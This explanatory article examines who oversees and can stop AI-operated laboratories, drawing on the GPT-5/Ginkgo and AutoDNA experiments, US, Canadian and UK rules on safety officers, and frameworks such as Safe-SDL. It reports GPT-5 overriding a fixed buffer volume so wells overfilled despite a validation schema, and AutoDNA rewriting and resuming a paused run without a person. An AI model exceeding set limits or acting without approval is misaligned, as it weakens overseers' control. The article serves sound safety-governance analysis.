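# Safety officers in AI-operated laboratories: who is told, who can suspend work, and when

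## What is an AI-operated laboratory, and what changes when no one is in the room?

In an AI-operated laboratory, AI software chooses or plans experiments and automated equipment carries them out. Researchers also call it a self-driving or autonomous laboratory. The idea is older than today's language models. Adam, a "robot scientist" designed in 2004, generated hypotheses about yeast metabolism and tested them with its own laboratory automation, according to *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, a review of the field. Its successor Eve, from 2015, used machine learning to pick out promising drug candidates instead of testing every compound.

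Newer systems use large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to plan experiments, so a scientist can ask for one in ordinary sentences. On its page *What is an autonomous lab?*, Ginkgo Bioworks, a Massachusetts company that builds robotic laboratories, draws a similar line between automation and autonomy. The user of an automated lab specifies each movement of a pipette tip, while the user of an autonomous lab specifies what to measure.

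Some of these laboratories run through the night. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots grind, bake and x-ray powders past midnight with nobody present, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*

A laboratory is operating autonomously when experiments proceed without a person approving each step, even if a technician is standing beside the robot. An empty room doesn't by itself mean the work is autonomous, since a conventional robot can repeat a fixed recipe all night with nobody there. Difficulties arise when nobody has approved the next step and nobody is present to see it happen. Someone must still be responsible for the work during those hours, and the institution has to decide beforehand who is told about a problem and who may stop the run.

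### One experimental cycle

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues, February 2026) describes an attempt by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks to make a protein more cheaply. GPT-5 designed the experiments in San Francisco, and robots carried them out in Boston at a cloud laboratory, a remotely controlled facility that runs experiments submitted by outside users. The experiments used cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins from the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of in living cells. The recipe has many ingredients, including salts, sugars, amino acids and DNA, and their proportions determine how much protein it produces and at what cost. The test protein glows green, so its brightness measures the yield.

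A cycle went like this:

1. GPT-5 proposed a batch of plates. A plate is a plastic tray with 384 small wells, and each design specified 78 different mixtures in four copies, alongside controls.
2. Software checked each design against a schema, a formal set of rules covering plate layout, controls, permitted volumes and the reagents in stock. Some designs always failed, so the team generated twice as many as it needed.
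3. More software translated the surviving designs into instructions for the robots.
4. Robotic arms and a transport track moved the plates between instruments. Dispensers filled the wells, and an incubator then held them at 30 °C, usually for 20 hours.
5. A plate reader measured the fluorescence. The results went back to GPT-5, which analysed them, wrote a notebook entry and proposed the next batch.

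Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reported that GPT-5's part of each cycle took about an hour. The incubation alone takes longer than a working day, so a laboratory that wants this pace has to run overnight.

Over six months the robots tested about 36,000 mixtures, 29,527 of them in the six main rounds. All were recipes that GPT-5 tried within one kind of experiment, whose physical procedure people had written. The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best published method. All of the paper's authors are current or former employees of the two companies, which paid for the work. WNYC's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* noted that the paper had not been peer reviewed.

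AutoDNA, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, leaves more of the cycle to software. Its developers published it in *Nature* on 4 November 2026 (中村, 2026, *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*). An earlier version of the paper, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), describes how six agents, which are language-model programs with separate tasks, divide the work. The planning agent drafts a procedure with help from an agent that searches the literature, and drops any draft that needs reagents the inventory agent cannot supply. A programming agent then writes the control code. An execution agent schedules the code, runs it on the instruments and sends back the results. If the results fall short, a hypothesis agent suggests what to change.

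The programming agent can write code for each instrument because it first reduces the manual to a few named operations. For a thermal cycler, which heats and cools samples, these include "set the temperature" and "start". Before the code reaches any hardware, AutoDNA runs it in a simulation that tracks liquid volumes and each container's position, according to 新浪网's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper.

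In one demonstration in the 2025 version, the agents had to raise the yield of a DNA synthesis and then shorten the synthesis. Nobody told them which variables to explore. They switched the washing buffer, added a surfactant and increased several concentrations, which raised the yield per step from 93% to 98%. Then they tried a shorter reaction and stopped when the yield dropped. The largest demonstration stored a digital message in 78 strands of DNA and read it back without error. In the *Nature* version, this took about 203.5 hours, spanning at least eight nights, and 11,382 hardware operations on more than 20 kinds of instrument.

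The two designs differ in how much a safety reviewer could check in advance. Ginkgo's staff chose not to let GPT-5 write robot protocols and confined it to recipes within fixed limits, so a reviewer could in principle have read all the protocols, permitted volumes and reagents before each round began. An AutoDNA procedure does not exist until a user asks for it, and it can change while it runs. When two users' experiments needed the same heater, the software paused one, rewrote its code to use a thermal cycler, and resumed it without a person lifting the pause.

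### What people still did

Smith and colleagues say human intervention in the experiments was mostly preparing, loading and unloading reagents and consumables, but their list of who did what includes much more. Ginkgo staff wrote every robot protocol, the validation schema and the code that connected GPT-5 to the laboratory. They grew the bacteria and broke them open, made the protein standards, tested by hand how well the dispensers handled difficult reagents, and repeated the best recipes manually in small tubes. Six people monitored the laboratory remotely.

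Staff also controlled which materials came into the building. GPT-5 repeatedly suggested reagents that were not on its list. The team had it rank the suggestions, bought those that were commercially available and added them for later rounds. The purchase is an obvious place for a safety check, because a new material was the one thing in this set-up that could have changed the hazard, and a person already had to buy it before it could be used.

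新浪网 reported that during AutoDNA's long run, people cleared away waste at intervals and restocked supplies when the system prompted them. 中村 adds that people maintain the instruments. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, reviewed the *Nature* paper and found that people also built and configured the laboratory, prepared the reagents, interpreted some of the results and helped after a few equipment failures. If a run that lasts more than a week sometimes needs a person to help after a failure, someone has to be reachable throughout.

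Julius Lucks, a synthetic biologist, told *Nature* reporter Heidi Ledford that whoever sets up such an operation is then out of the loop and "can't keep track of it". Haibo Chen, a co-author of the AutoDNA paper, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan with additional guardrails, including explicit steps for human authorization and the ability to monitor and pause experiments in progress. Turner reproduces both remarks.

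Chen's answer lists what building such a laboratory would require, but leaves open who authorizes work, at which steps, and who pauses a run overnight. The demonstrations gave little reason to settle this because they involved only nucleic acids, with no manipulation of cells or animals. James Zou, a Stanford data scientist who wrote the commentary accompanying the paper, pointed out that simulating the code can catch a missing sample tube but does not address requests for things nobody should make. For that, he wants someone to screen proposed experiments before they start.

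### Who answers for the work

Research institutions already have people for much of this. An institution appoints a safety officer, such as a biosafety, chemical hygiene or radiation safety officer, to oversee a class of hazard. The officer's legal powers depend on the hazard. The principal investigator (PI) is the scientist who leads the research and is responsible for how it is conducted. An institutional biosafety committee reviews and approves the institution's work with biological material that is hazardous or recombinant (containing DNA joined from different sources). The on-call operator receives and acts on alerts while the laboratory runs unattended. At the A-Lab, this can be a graduate student asleep at home.

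Software can imitate some of what these people do. In the first three rounds of the GPT-5 work, a second language model with the persona of a "principal investigator" critiqued the designs, and its scores helped determine which ones ran. Smith and colleagues could not establish that higher-scoring designs were better. Even if they had, the model would have been only a reviewer, because an institution cannot hold it accountable for a bad decision.

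### What an empty room takes away and what it adds

*Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024), an early statement of the safety problem, compares these laboratories with self-driving cars. It argues that as the laboratories take on more kinds of chemistry, the field needs safeguards against accidents "that range from near-misses to catastrophic failures". The comparison is useful, but a car usually has someone inside who has a strong interest in noticing when something is wrong, while an AI-operated laboratory may have no one in the room.

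A person in the room notices things that nobody planned to measure, such as the smell of solvent or hot insulation, or the sound of an unbalanced centrifuge before it breaks. Sensors can replace part of this, but only for hazards that somebody thought of when fitting them. Biology adds problems that trigger no alarm. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, drift over time, contamination and sample mix-ups.

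People also stop when something looks wrong. For one plate in the Ginkgo work, GPT-5 wrote code that converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand, so the wells contained only glucose and ribose instead of a long list of ingredients. A technician filling that plate by hand would very likely have stopped and asked somebody. The robots finished the plate, and the team found the mistake afterwards. The only consequence was a plate with no protein.

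A person in the room would not necessarily have stopped every bad run. GPT-5 once designed a mixture with so many new reagents that the amount of water came out below zero. According to Scientific American, technicians saw the problem and ran the experiments anyway, at a slightly larger volume. Smith and colleagues give a different account of what is probably the same plate, in which GPT-5 overrode the fixed volume of a base buffer to make room, the wells went over their 20-microlitre total, and the team discovered the flaw only after the run. If the technicians did notice in time, continuing was reasonable, given that the wells held salts, sugars and bacterial extract. They could also make that decision with the plate in view. When no one is in the room, somebody has to decide in advance whether a flawed run should continue, for a design that nobody has seen yet.

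Finally, people intervene more slowly when no one is in the room. A person at the bench can cut the power or close a valve within seconds, while someone at home has to wake up, log in and work with only what the cameras show and the remote controls allow.

Automation also has safety benefits. An automated laboratory can keep a far more complete record than a tired person with a notebook. From the fourth round on, the Ginkgo team gave GPT-5 reagent lot numbers, liquid-handling errors and actual incubation times, and the same data would let an investigator reconstruct an incident almost minute by minute. A log contains only what the instruments measured, however, so it would not record the smell of solvent. Automation also exposes fewer people to hazards, since nobody breathes in the contents of a vessel that breaks in an empty room. The remaining exposure falls on the people who load reagents,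 clear waste or go in after a failure, and they may know the state of the room only from a screen.

Automation also repeats errors. A slip of the hand spoils one tube or one batch, while a wrong number in a protocol or a badly made stock solution affects every run that uses it until somebody notices. The last main round of the GPT-5 work comprised 128 plates. Scientific American reported that Recursion, a drug-discovery company in Salt Lake City, can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week. But corrections spread just as widely. After the overfilled plate, the Ginkgo team changed the schema so that no later design could repeat that error.

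### Faults, near misses and incidents

If a laboratory halts and wakes someone for every minor problem, its staff will soon ignore the alerts, so it needs to classify problems. An ordinary equipment fault stops or degrades the work without endangering anything or crossing a limit. For example, when a rack jams at the A-Lab, the robots halt, somebody frees the rack, and the work resumes.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. In one AutoDNA experiment, the simulation showed that the code would have tried to read fluorescence before the sample container was in the instrument. This would probably have only wasted a measurement, but a similar mistake with a heater or a centrifuge could do damage, which is a reason to record the near miss even though the simulation caught it.

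An incident is an event that harmed people, material or the environment, breached a limit or defeated a safeguard. The overfilled Ginkgo plate qualifies because the wells exceeded their permitted volume and the design had passed the schema meant to block it. It counts even though the excess was only a few microlitres of salt solution, because the schema would have passed the same design with any liquid, and another laboratory's wells might hold something toxic.

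A spilled sample is harder to classify. Any spill is an incident under a strict reading of the definition, because material is lost. At the A-Lab, though, a spill just halts the robots until someone fixes the problem, as several other mishaps do. That response is probably fine for a few grams of a harmless oxide. A spilled culture of an infectious organism is an incident on any reading, but the two spills could look much the same on a night camera.

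## What powers do existing rules give a safety officer?

US rules create separate safety officers for chemicals, recombinant DNA, radioactive material and the most dangerous pathogens, with different powers. If an officer sees a spilled culture on a night camera, their power to stop the robots depends on what the culture was. Broadly, the radiation officer has an express power to stop unsafe work, though it comes from the employer, while the chemical and biological officers mostly advise and report.

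### Chemicals and recombinant DNA

The laboratory standard of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), *Occupational exposure to hazardous chemicals in laboratories*, creates the post of chemical hygiene officer. The employer designates an employee to provide "technical guidance" on the chemical hygiene plan, a written programme of procedures, protective equipment and work practices. This guidance is advice, so a PI who ignores it is not disobeying an order. The definition also leaves the officer's rank and job description to the employer. A company could satisfy it by appointing its head of safety and letting that person shut down any bench in the building, or by appointing a junior chemist whom the senior ones ignore.

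OSHA offers fuller advice in an appendix to the standard. Its *Occupational Exposure to Hazardous Chemicals in Laboratories (Non-Mandatory Appendix); Technical Amendment* (2013) updated the appendix with material from a National Academy of Sciences handbook. Employers do not have to follow the appendix, so it cannot give the officer a power that the employer has withheld.

The biosafety officer's post is established by the NIH Guidelines, the US National Institutes of Health's rules for research with recombinant and synthetic DNA. Section IV-B divides responsibility among the institution, its biosafety committee, the officer and the PI. Much of the officer's job is inspecting and reporting. A 2011 Harvard Medical School policy noted that the Guidelines require biosafety officers, or people they have trained, to inspect laboratories periodically. Harvard's committee asked the officers to submit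 their inspection dates every month, along with any significant or chronic problems, which its director could then raise with the chair. This is a reasonable way to catch a laboratory with sloppy habits, but it is too slow to stop a run that is already going wrong.

Some institutions use stronger words. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *IBC overview*, a chart of its biosafety programme, places the biosafety officer under "Enforcement" and the institutional biosafety committee under "Management". The officer's duties include identifying problems, ensuring compliance, surveying facilities and advising the committee and the PIs. An officer might well conclude that ensuring compliance includes halting an unapproved experiment, but a PI could object that the chart does not list that power. The committee approves the research and could presumably withdraw its approval, but it would have to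 convene first.

### Radiation

Hospitals and other medical users of radioactive material work under NRC's *Authority and responsibilities for the radiation protection program*, a rule of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The licensee's management must appoint a radiation safety officer, who accepts the responsibility in writing, and must put the officer's authority and duties in writing too. It must also give the officer enough authority, "organizational freedom", time and resources to:

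- identify radiation safety problems
- initiate, recommend or provide corrective actions
- stop unsafe operations
- verify that people have carried out the corrections.

The third item is the express power that the chemical and biosafety officers lack. Strictly, the rule requires the licensee to give the officer this power. If the licensee never did so, the officer might have trouble stopping work when a problem arose, but the licensee would be in breach of a federal regulation, and a manager who overruled the officer would have to consider that.

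The word "unsafe" also gives the officer considerable discretion. The officer can act before anyone is hurt or any instrument shows a reading over a limit. This is useful for unattended work, when the officer may have only a blurred camera image and a sensor that has stopped reporting. The rule does not specify who may restart the operation, although an officer who must verify the corrections clearly has some part in the restart.

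Management may arrange cover for an absent radiation safety officer but does not have to. It may appoint associate radiation safety officers, and the officer may delegate duties and tasks to them, but not authority or responsibility for the programme. A qualified person can also serve as temporary officer, with all the officer's functions, for up to 60 days a year if the licensee notifies the Commission. That is enough for holidays and short illnesses, but not for a laboratory that runs every night while its officer sleeps. Such a laboratory would do better to instruct its on-call operator in writing to stop a run under stated conditions, which the rule does not forbid.

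The UK's Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017 treat the same hazard differently. An employer consults a radiation protection adviser, whose role is to advise on how to comply, and also appoints a radiation protection supervisor to oversee work in areas that have local safety rules. Legislators chose whether an officer would command or advise, since the hazard itself does not settle it. An institution setting up an AI-operated laboratory can make the same choice where the law leaves it free.

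### Dangerous pathogens

The US government keeps a list of "select agents", pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe threat to public health, such as Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and ricin. Under eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005), the federal regulations for this material, an institution must register and designate a responsible official. The government approves the official only after a security risk assessment. The role is more than advisory, because the official acts on behalf of the institution and must ensure that it complies with the regulations.

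The regulations do not expressly give the responsible official a power to stop work. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official Resource Manual* lists what the official's authority includes: direct input into changes in operations, personnel and facilities, a position senior enough that staff recognise the authority, access to senior management, and some influence over budgets. It does not list stopping an experiment. Someone who can act for the institution can presumably stop an experiment in its name. But "direct input" is weaker than "stop unsafe operations", and an institution could avoid disputes by writing the power into the official's delegation.

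The regulations require the responsible official to have a physical presence at the institution, "not merely a telephonic or audio/visual" one, and to be able to respond to incidents there in a timely manner. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Policy Statement* on approvals adds that nobody may be the responsible official of more than one institution. A company therefore could not have one official oversee several high-hazard robotic laboratories from headquarters. What counts as timely at night depends on the institution's own incident response plan.

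Under the regulations, an institution "may" designate alternates, and the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* recommends this as best practice. An alternate is closer to a necessity, because the person who takes over when the official is absent must be someone the institution has already appointed and the programme has already approved, according to another page of the Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official Resource Manual*. A federal security assessment can't be arranged at short notice, so an institution without an alternate has no one to step in.

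Canada has a comparable post, the biological safety officer, for every holder of a licence to work with human pathogens or toxins. Under the Government of Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Regulations* (2015), the officer checks licence applications, arranges training, conducts inspections and audits, and helps investigate incidents. If someone keeps breaking the rules after a warning, the officer informs the licence holder in writing. The regulations list no power to stop the work. They make it a condition of every licence that nobody obstructs the officer in these functions, but a scientist who lets a run continue against the officer's wishes is not clearly obstructing any of them.

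The Canadian officer can also require anyone working under the licence to hand over records the officer needs. In an AI-operated laboratory, these would include instrument logs, the code that ran and the instructions users gave the planning software, so the officer could at least find out what happened.

Under the current text of the Government of Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2026), the applicant for a licence designates the safety officer. If the officer leaves, the licence holder must designate a replacement without delay. The section on designation does not provide for a deputy.

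| Officer | Who appoints | Advises or commands | Express power to stop work | Deputy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical hygiene officer (US) | Employer | Advises | None in the definition | None in the definition |
| Biosafety officer (US, NIH Guidelines) | Institution | Mostly inspects, reports and advises | None | Trained alternates may carry out inspections |
| Radiation safety officer (US, medical licensees) | Licensee's management | Commands | Yes; the licensee must provide it | Optional |
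| Responsible official (US, select agents) | Institution, with federal approval | Acts for the institution | None, though the general authority probably covers it | Optional, but only an approved alternate can step in |
| Biological safety officer (Canada) | Licence applicant | Monitors, advises and reports | None | No deputy; prompt replacement if the officer leaves |
| Radiation protection adviser (UK) | Employer | Advises | None | Not required |

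### What universities add

An institution can give its officers more power than the law does. The University of Michigan's *Research and Academic Safety Policy* (2015, last revised 12 January 2026) explicitly gives a wide range of people the power to stop work. The policy covers research and teaching with potentially hazardous materials or equipment on the Ann Arbor campus.

Under Michigan's rules, everyone in a laboratory, including students and visitors, has a responsibility to suspend their own work if they believe it could harm people or infrastructure. This suspension is a pause, because the work continues once somebody has resolved the problem.

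Faculty and staff can go further and stop any activity that presents an immediate danger to people, infrastructure, the public or the environment, and the policy requires them to do so. Whoever stops the activity must immediately tell the laboratory's director, the department chair, the unit's safety committee and the university's Environment, Health & Safety department (EHS). Work may not resume until the director, the committee and EHS have verified that suitable controls are in place.

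Senior people can also issue formal stop-work orders. A department chair, for example, can issue one to a whole research programme for serious or continued violations. The assistant vice president who heads EHS decides any dispute about how serious the matter is. If an imminent hazard could cause death, serious injury or significant damage, the assistant vice president or a designee can order an immediate stop, which remains in force until EHS verifies that the laboratory has dealt with the problem.

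A biosafety officer at Michigan therefore doesn't need authority from the NIH Guidelines to stop a dangerous experiment, because any member of staff can stop one. The assistant vice president can also act through a designee, so EHS can have someone on duty at night who can issue an order.

Such a policy would need clarifying before it could govern a laboratory that runs itself. The stop-work clause covers immediate danger, but much that goes wrong with robots poses no such danger. The overfilled Ginkgo plate, for instance, endangered nobody, even though a safeguard had failed. A Michigan staff member who wanted to stop the next round because of a similar failure would have to persuade the director or argue that the laboratory was seriously violating a policy.

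Staff may stop anyone's dangerous activity, but students are responsible only for their own work. At the A-Lab, the person on call can be a graduate student, and it is unclear whether a run that software planned and a robot is carrying out counts as that student's work. It presumably does, and Michigan separately expects graduate research assistants to suspend work when they are uncertain about the procedure. Still, a student who has to decide at night whether to ruin a week of somebody else's experiment should have a clearer answer. A one-sentence rule giving the on-call operator the same stop-work authority as staff would provide it.

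Under the policy, the person who leads a laboratory is also ultimately accountable for its safety, and the authority to make final decisions "resides solely with this individual". A stubborn PI might quote that line to resist a stop-work order. But the policy also has stop-work clauses, so the line must mean that the PI decides how to do the work safely, while EHS can stop it. It would be better for the PI and EHS to discuss this before an incident.

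### Workers' own right to stop

At some sites, workers have a legal right to stop work as well as permission under site policy. Under 10 CFR Part 851, the Energy Department's safety rule for contractors at its sites, workers may decline a task if they reasonably believe it carries an imminent risk of death or serious injury and there is too little time to go through the usual channels. They may also stop work when they discover that employees face an imminent danger or another serious hazard, if they act responsibly and follow the site's procedures. The rule is relevant to the A-Lab because it belongs to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, an Energy Department site.

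These rights protect anyone who has to go into the room. An on-call operator who gets a furnace alarm can refuse to go in and check. The rights apply less clearly when the room is empty, because a furnace that overheats at night with nobody nearby endangers no employee, at least until the fire brigade arrives. The operator might reasonably treat it as a serious hazard to whoever comes in next. But the Michigan clause applies directly, because it covers danger to infrastructure and the environment.

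### When a regulator suspends the work

A regulator can withdraw the permission a laboratory depends on. For select agents, the regulations in eCFR allow the federal government to suspend an institution's registration if the institution does not meet the requirements, or if suspension is necessary to protect public health and safety. The institution must then immediately stop all use of the material, secure it against theft, loss or release, and follow the government's instructions for disposing of it. This applies even if a robot is halfway through its queue, so somebody at the institution has to know how to stop the queue without leaving the material unsecured.

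Canada has a slow procedure and a fast one for suspending a licence. Under the main body of the Government of Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2009), the Minister of Health may suspend a licence if the work breaks the law or poses an undue risk to the public. The Minister must first let the licence holder respond. The decision is sent by registered mail and takes effect 31 days after the licence holder receives it. If the licence holder asks for a review within 30 days, the decision is put on hold while a committee of three experts considers it. The committee has 60 days to report, or longer if the Minister allows, and the Minister then has another 60 days to make a final decision.

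This kind of procedure can deal with a poorly managed laboratory, but it is too slow to stop an individual run that goes wrong. Between receiving the letter and having to stop, a laboratory could complete three consecutive runs as long as AutoDNA's longest demonstration.

The Act provides a much faster route when the Minister sees a serious and imminent danger. The Minister tells the licence holder orally, and the suspension takes effect immediately, with no chance to object first. Written notice follows within five days, and asking for a review does not delay the suspension. The licence holder must promptly inform everyone who works under the licence. In an AI-operated laboratory, at least one of those people needs to be able to halt the software, because the robots can keep running after the staff have been told to stop.

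Regulators can also suspend work because an institution has lost its officer. A US institution that loses its responsible official must notify the government immediately, and may keep using select agents only if it appoints a replacement the government has approved. In Canada, the Minister may suspend a licence if its biological safety officer does not ordinarily live in the country. An officer's resignation or move abroad can therefore stop a laboratory's work, even if the officer has no express power to stop an experiment.

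### Should the officer be independent of the PI?

Under the Canadian Act, a scientist who applies for a licence in their own name can also be the biological safety officer. The older text, in the Government of Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2015), already allowed this, and Parliament kept the provision when it rewrote the section in 2026. The health minister said in a Government of Canada news release that the amendments would reduce red tape while protecting public health. Similarly, under the US select agent rules, an individual who registers personally automatically becomes the responsible official.

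By contrast, the US radiation rule requires that the officer have organizational freedom. A licensee with two or more types of medical use covered by specified parts of the regulations must also set up a radiation safety committee, which must include a manager who is neither the radiation safety officer nor an authorized user of the material.

The argument for independence is largely about who pays for a stop. A PI who halts a run loses samples, robot time and perhaps a deadline. Those losses are certain, whereas the accident that the halt might prevent will usually not happen anyway. Somebody who bears all the losses will tend to let the run finish, without any bad faith. Automation raises the stakes, because a halt can spoil a whole round of plates instead of one. The PI may also have built the system, and will find it harder than an outsider would to believe that it is misbehaving. An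 officer who answers to someone else has none of these reasons to carry on. (The officer probably has the opposite bias, since nobody blames a safety officer for a discovery that a cancelled experiment never made.)

However, a distant officer may not understand the experiment. The Ginkgo technicians who, according to Scientific American, knowingly ran a flawed mixture also knew it was harmless. An officer across town might have seen only a breached limit and stopped everything. Stopping an experiment without understanding it can be dangerous as well as expensive. For example, cutting the power to a reaction that needs constant cooling may cause an accident.

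Some rules partly address this worry by requiring competence. Canada's regulations require the officer to know enough microbiology for the risks that the licence covers. Under the US radiation rule, an associate officer can take on tasks only for the types of use that the licence lists for that person. Both requirements exclude people who know nothing about the hazard, but they don't ensure that the officer is an expert on a particular experiment.

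The objection is stronger the more the PI knows that the officer doesn't. At an ordinary bench the PI knows much more, because the PI usually designed the work. When software such as AutoDNA designs it instead, a PI who wakes to an alarm may have to read the same log as the officer to learn what the robots are doing. The PI still understands the materials better and knows which steps would be dangerous to interrupt, but can write that down in advance. An officer who has instructions for a safe stop needs fairly little expertise to halt a run. Judging whether it is safe to restart takes much more, but by then there is time to ask the PI.

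Independence therefore seems most valuable for suspension, where someone withdraws permission and the PI has the strongest interest in getting it back. It matters less for a pause, because an operator who sees something alarming should be able to pause a run whether they work for the PI or the safety department.

### Rules that assume a person

The provisions that define these officers' powers do not mention AI, robots or unattended experiments, and neither do Michigan's stop-work clauses. The pathogen and radiation rules still apply to an AI-operated laboratory because they regulate the material, regardless of who or what handles it. But several of them depend on a person being present or having made a decision.

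Michigan expects faculty who oversee hazardous work to be on campus at least two or three days a week. A faculty member who will be away for an extended period, such as a sabbatical, must name a proxy, who cannot be a student. A PI who is on campus every weekday would meet these requirements even if every autonomous run took place overnight while the PI was asleep.

The Canadian rules come closest to addressing remote work. Under the Government of Canada's Act as amended in March 2026, a licence holder must keep a list of everyone with authorized access to the facility, including remote access by telecommunication. An officer could use that list to find out who could have sent instructions to the robots on a given night, but not what the software then did.

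Notice requirements that depend on a person's decision are harder to apply when software makes the decision. Under the Canadian regulations, a person who intends to make a pathogen more virulent, more communicable or more resistant to treatment must notify the licence holder and the biological safety officer in writing. If planning software picks such a modification overnight, no person has formed the intention that triggers the notice. A licence holder working with the more dangerous classes of pathogen must also notify the Minister before changing equipment or standard procedures in a way that could affect containment. AutoDNA's switch to a different instrument in mid-experiment was a clever step with harmless DNA, but in a high-containment laboratory the same kind of substitution could require prior notice to the Minister. The obvious remedy is to set operating limits that block any such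 change until a person approves it and can give the notice.

The US select agent rules allow only government-approved individuals to have access to select agents, and access includes the ability to "carry, use, or manipulate" them. A remote user who can make a robot arm move a vial arguably has that ability and would need approval. Software that directs the same arm is not an individual, and the government cannot run a security assessment on it, so on a cautious reading, everyone who can give the software instructions would need approval.

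## How should duties be divided among the safety officer, the principal investigator and on-call staff?

Existing rules leave much of this division to the institution, which might look for a model in the engineering literature. One explicit model is *Safe-SDL* (2026), a framework that researchers at several Chinese universities and institutes released in February of that year. It splits an AI-operated laboratory into three layers and makes different people accountable for each:

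- Scientists and PIs answer for planning, where AI models design the experiments. Their concern is the purpose of the research and its ethics.
- Safety engineers and compliance officers answer for the layer that checks each plan before anything moves. They define the operating limits.
- System integrators and equipment vendors answer for physical execution. They guarantee that the hardware does only what the checking layer has approved.

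The three-layer map makes the chemist, the safety department and the vendor each answerable for something specific, because responsibility becomes diffuse when many people contribute to an AI system. Without the map, if a robot overheats a reaction, the chemist can blame the model, the safety department can say that nobody showed it the plan, and the vendor can say that the heater worked as instructed.

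The map also separates the person who wants a result from the person who sets the limits. In an example from *Safe-SDL*, the AI planner proposes adding a catalyst all at once. The checking layer rejects the command because a simulation predicts a temperature spike to 300 °C, more than the reactor can handle. The planner then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, which passes. Nobody has to be awake for this, but someone must already have entered the reactor's thermal limit correctly, a job the map gives to the safety engineers.

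### What the map leaves out

The map mostly covers what people build before a run starts, and has much less guidance for on-call staff who are called during the night.

*Safe-SDL* calls for a human on standby when software runs unsupervised within its limits, and the software escalates when it approaches a limit or meets something new. But the framework does not specify who should be on standby. On-call staff do not appear in the map, and none of the people who do appear is an obvious candidate to cover nights.

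If the checking layer refuses an experiment and the PI disagrees, someone has to decide whether to override the refusal. *Safe-SDL* leaves the question of what information operators would need for that decision to future research. It also warns that human oversight could become a rubber stamp as these systems get faster and harder to follow.

After a safety incident, the laboratory automatically drops to a lower level of autonomy, and it moves back up only after somebody has found the root cause and verified the correction. The procedure doesn't say who should do these two tasks. If the principal investigator does both, the person who most wants to resume work also certifies that it is safe.

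The vendor's guarantee that a valve will open on command also doesn't cover whether somebody put the right bottle underneath it. In *La Agente Óptima*, Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent that remotely plans reactions for a chemistry robot. The robot's software won't start until a technician at the robot's own computer certifies which vial is where. Any laboratory that relies on people to load its reagents needs someone on site to make this check.

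### Other proposals

*Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences*, a preprint from August 2026, mainly divides work between people and machines. Scientists set the goals and constraints, AI agents help plan, and instruments carry out experiments and return evidence that software can check. People then verify the results and govern "high-consequence decisions".

This conflicts with *Safe-SDL* on who sets the constraints, giving that job to scientists instead of safety staff. The difference hardly matters for a harmless experiment, but in a hazardous one, a PI who sets the limits could also widen them when they interfere with the work. "High-consequence decisions" would also need a list of what counts, because stopping a week-long run has serious consequences for the PI, while letting it continue may have serious consequences for the building.

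*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a November review of AI systems that act on physical experiments, addresses the problem more directly. It recommends that laboratories define "safe stop and recovery authority" as part of equipment safety. It also calls for human authority over goals, scope and ambiguous outcomes to be explicit and logged, and for records to identify who made any irreversible decision. It does not specify who should hold the authority, which is understandable because the review covers Mars rovers as well as chemistry robots, and no single job title would suit them all.

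Xu and colleagues also want this human authority to count among a system's stated operating conditions. If a laboratory advertises unattended operation but a graduate student has to intervene twice a night, the student is part of the system, and the institution should train the student and arrange cover.

*ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous systems, requires that when a system hands a problem to a person, its authorization state what qualifications that operator needs, how long the operator may take to respond, and what happens if nobody qualified answers in time. An on-call rota that lists only names and phone numbers would not include any of this information.

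In an interview published by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, home of the A-Lab, members of the lab's Robotics & Emerging Technologies Subcommittee say they are developing a robotics risk assessment and safety policy. They plan to use robotics as the example for later work on other technologies, including AI, cybersecurity and the site's existing unsupervised operations. They also hope to determine whether the existing safety systems need adjusting or the new hazards need new processes.

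The subcommittee includes programmers, engineers, the divisions' safety coordinators and staff from environmental health and safety, emergency services, facilities and IT. This mix is sensible for an AI-operated laboratory, because IT staff may be the ones who can cut off remote access, and facilities staff may be the ones who know what happens when the ventilation stops. The subcommittee also considers risks to samples, equipment and infrastructure, which would suffer most of the damage from a night-time accident in an empty room. The members describe policy work and advice but do not mention any power to stop an experiment, so A-Lab staff who need an immediate decision would have to get it from someone else.

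### Control over the limits

Anyone who can change the operating limits can undo the work of the person who set them. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) describe their AI agent in a Toronto laboratory, which chose which reaction samples to inject into an instrument that separates a mixture and identifies its components by mass. Before the agent could start, a researcher had to approve the objective, the method, the volume and number of injections, and the wells the agent could sample. The researcher also had to switch the agent on separately. When the agent tried to submit an injection before the researcher had done so, the software blocked it.

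About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went into the campaign's record without passing through the approval workflow. The agent later worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from a researcher, submitting 13 wells and analysing 16 results.

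Nothing went wrong, and the campaign finished after 20 injections, so the old limit would have been enough. Liu and colleagues still rightly treat the episode as a limitation of their design. If the same record also held a maximum temperature or a list of permitted reagents, a direct edit could loosen those too, and the software would apply the new values all night.

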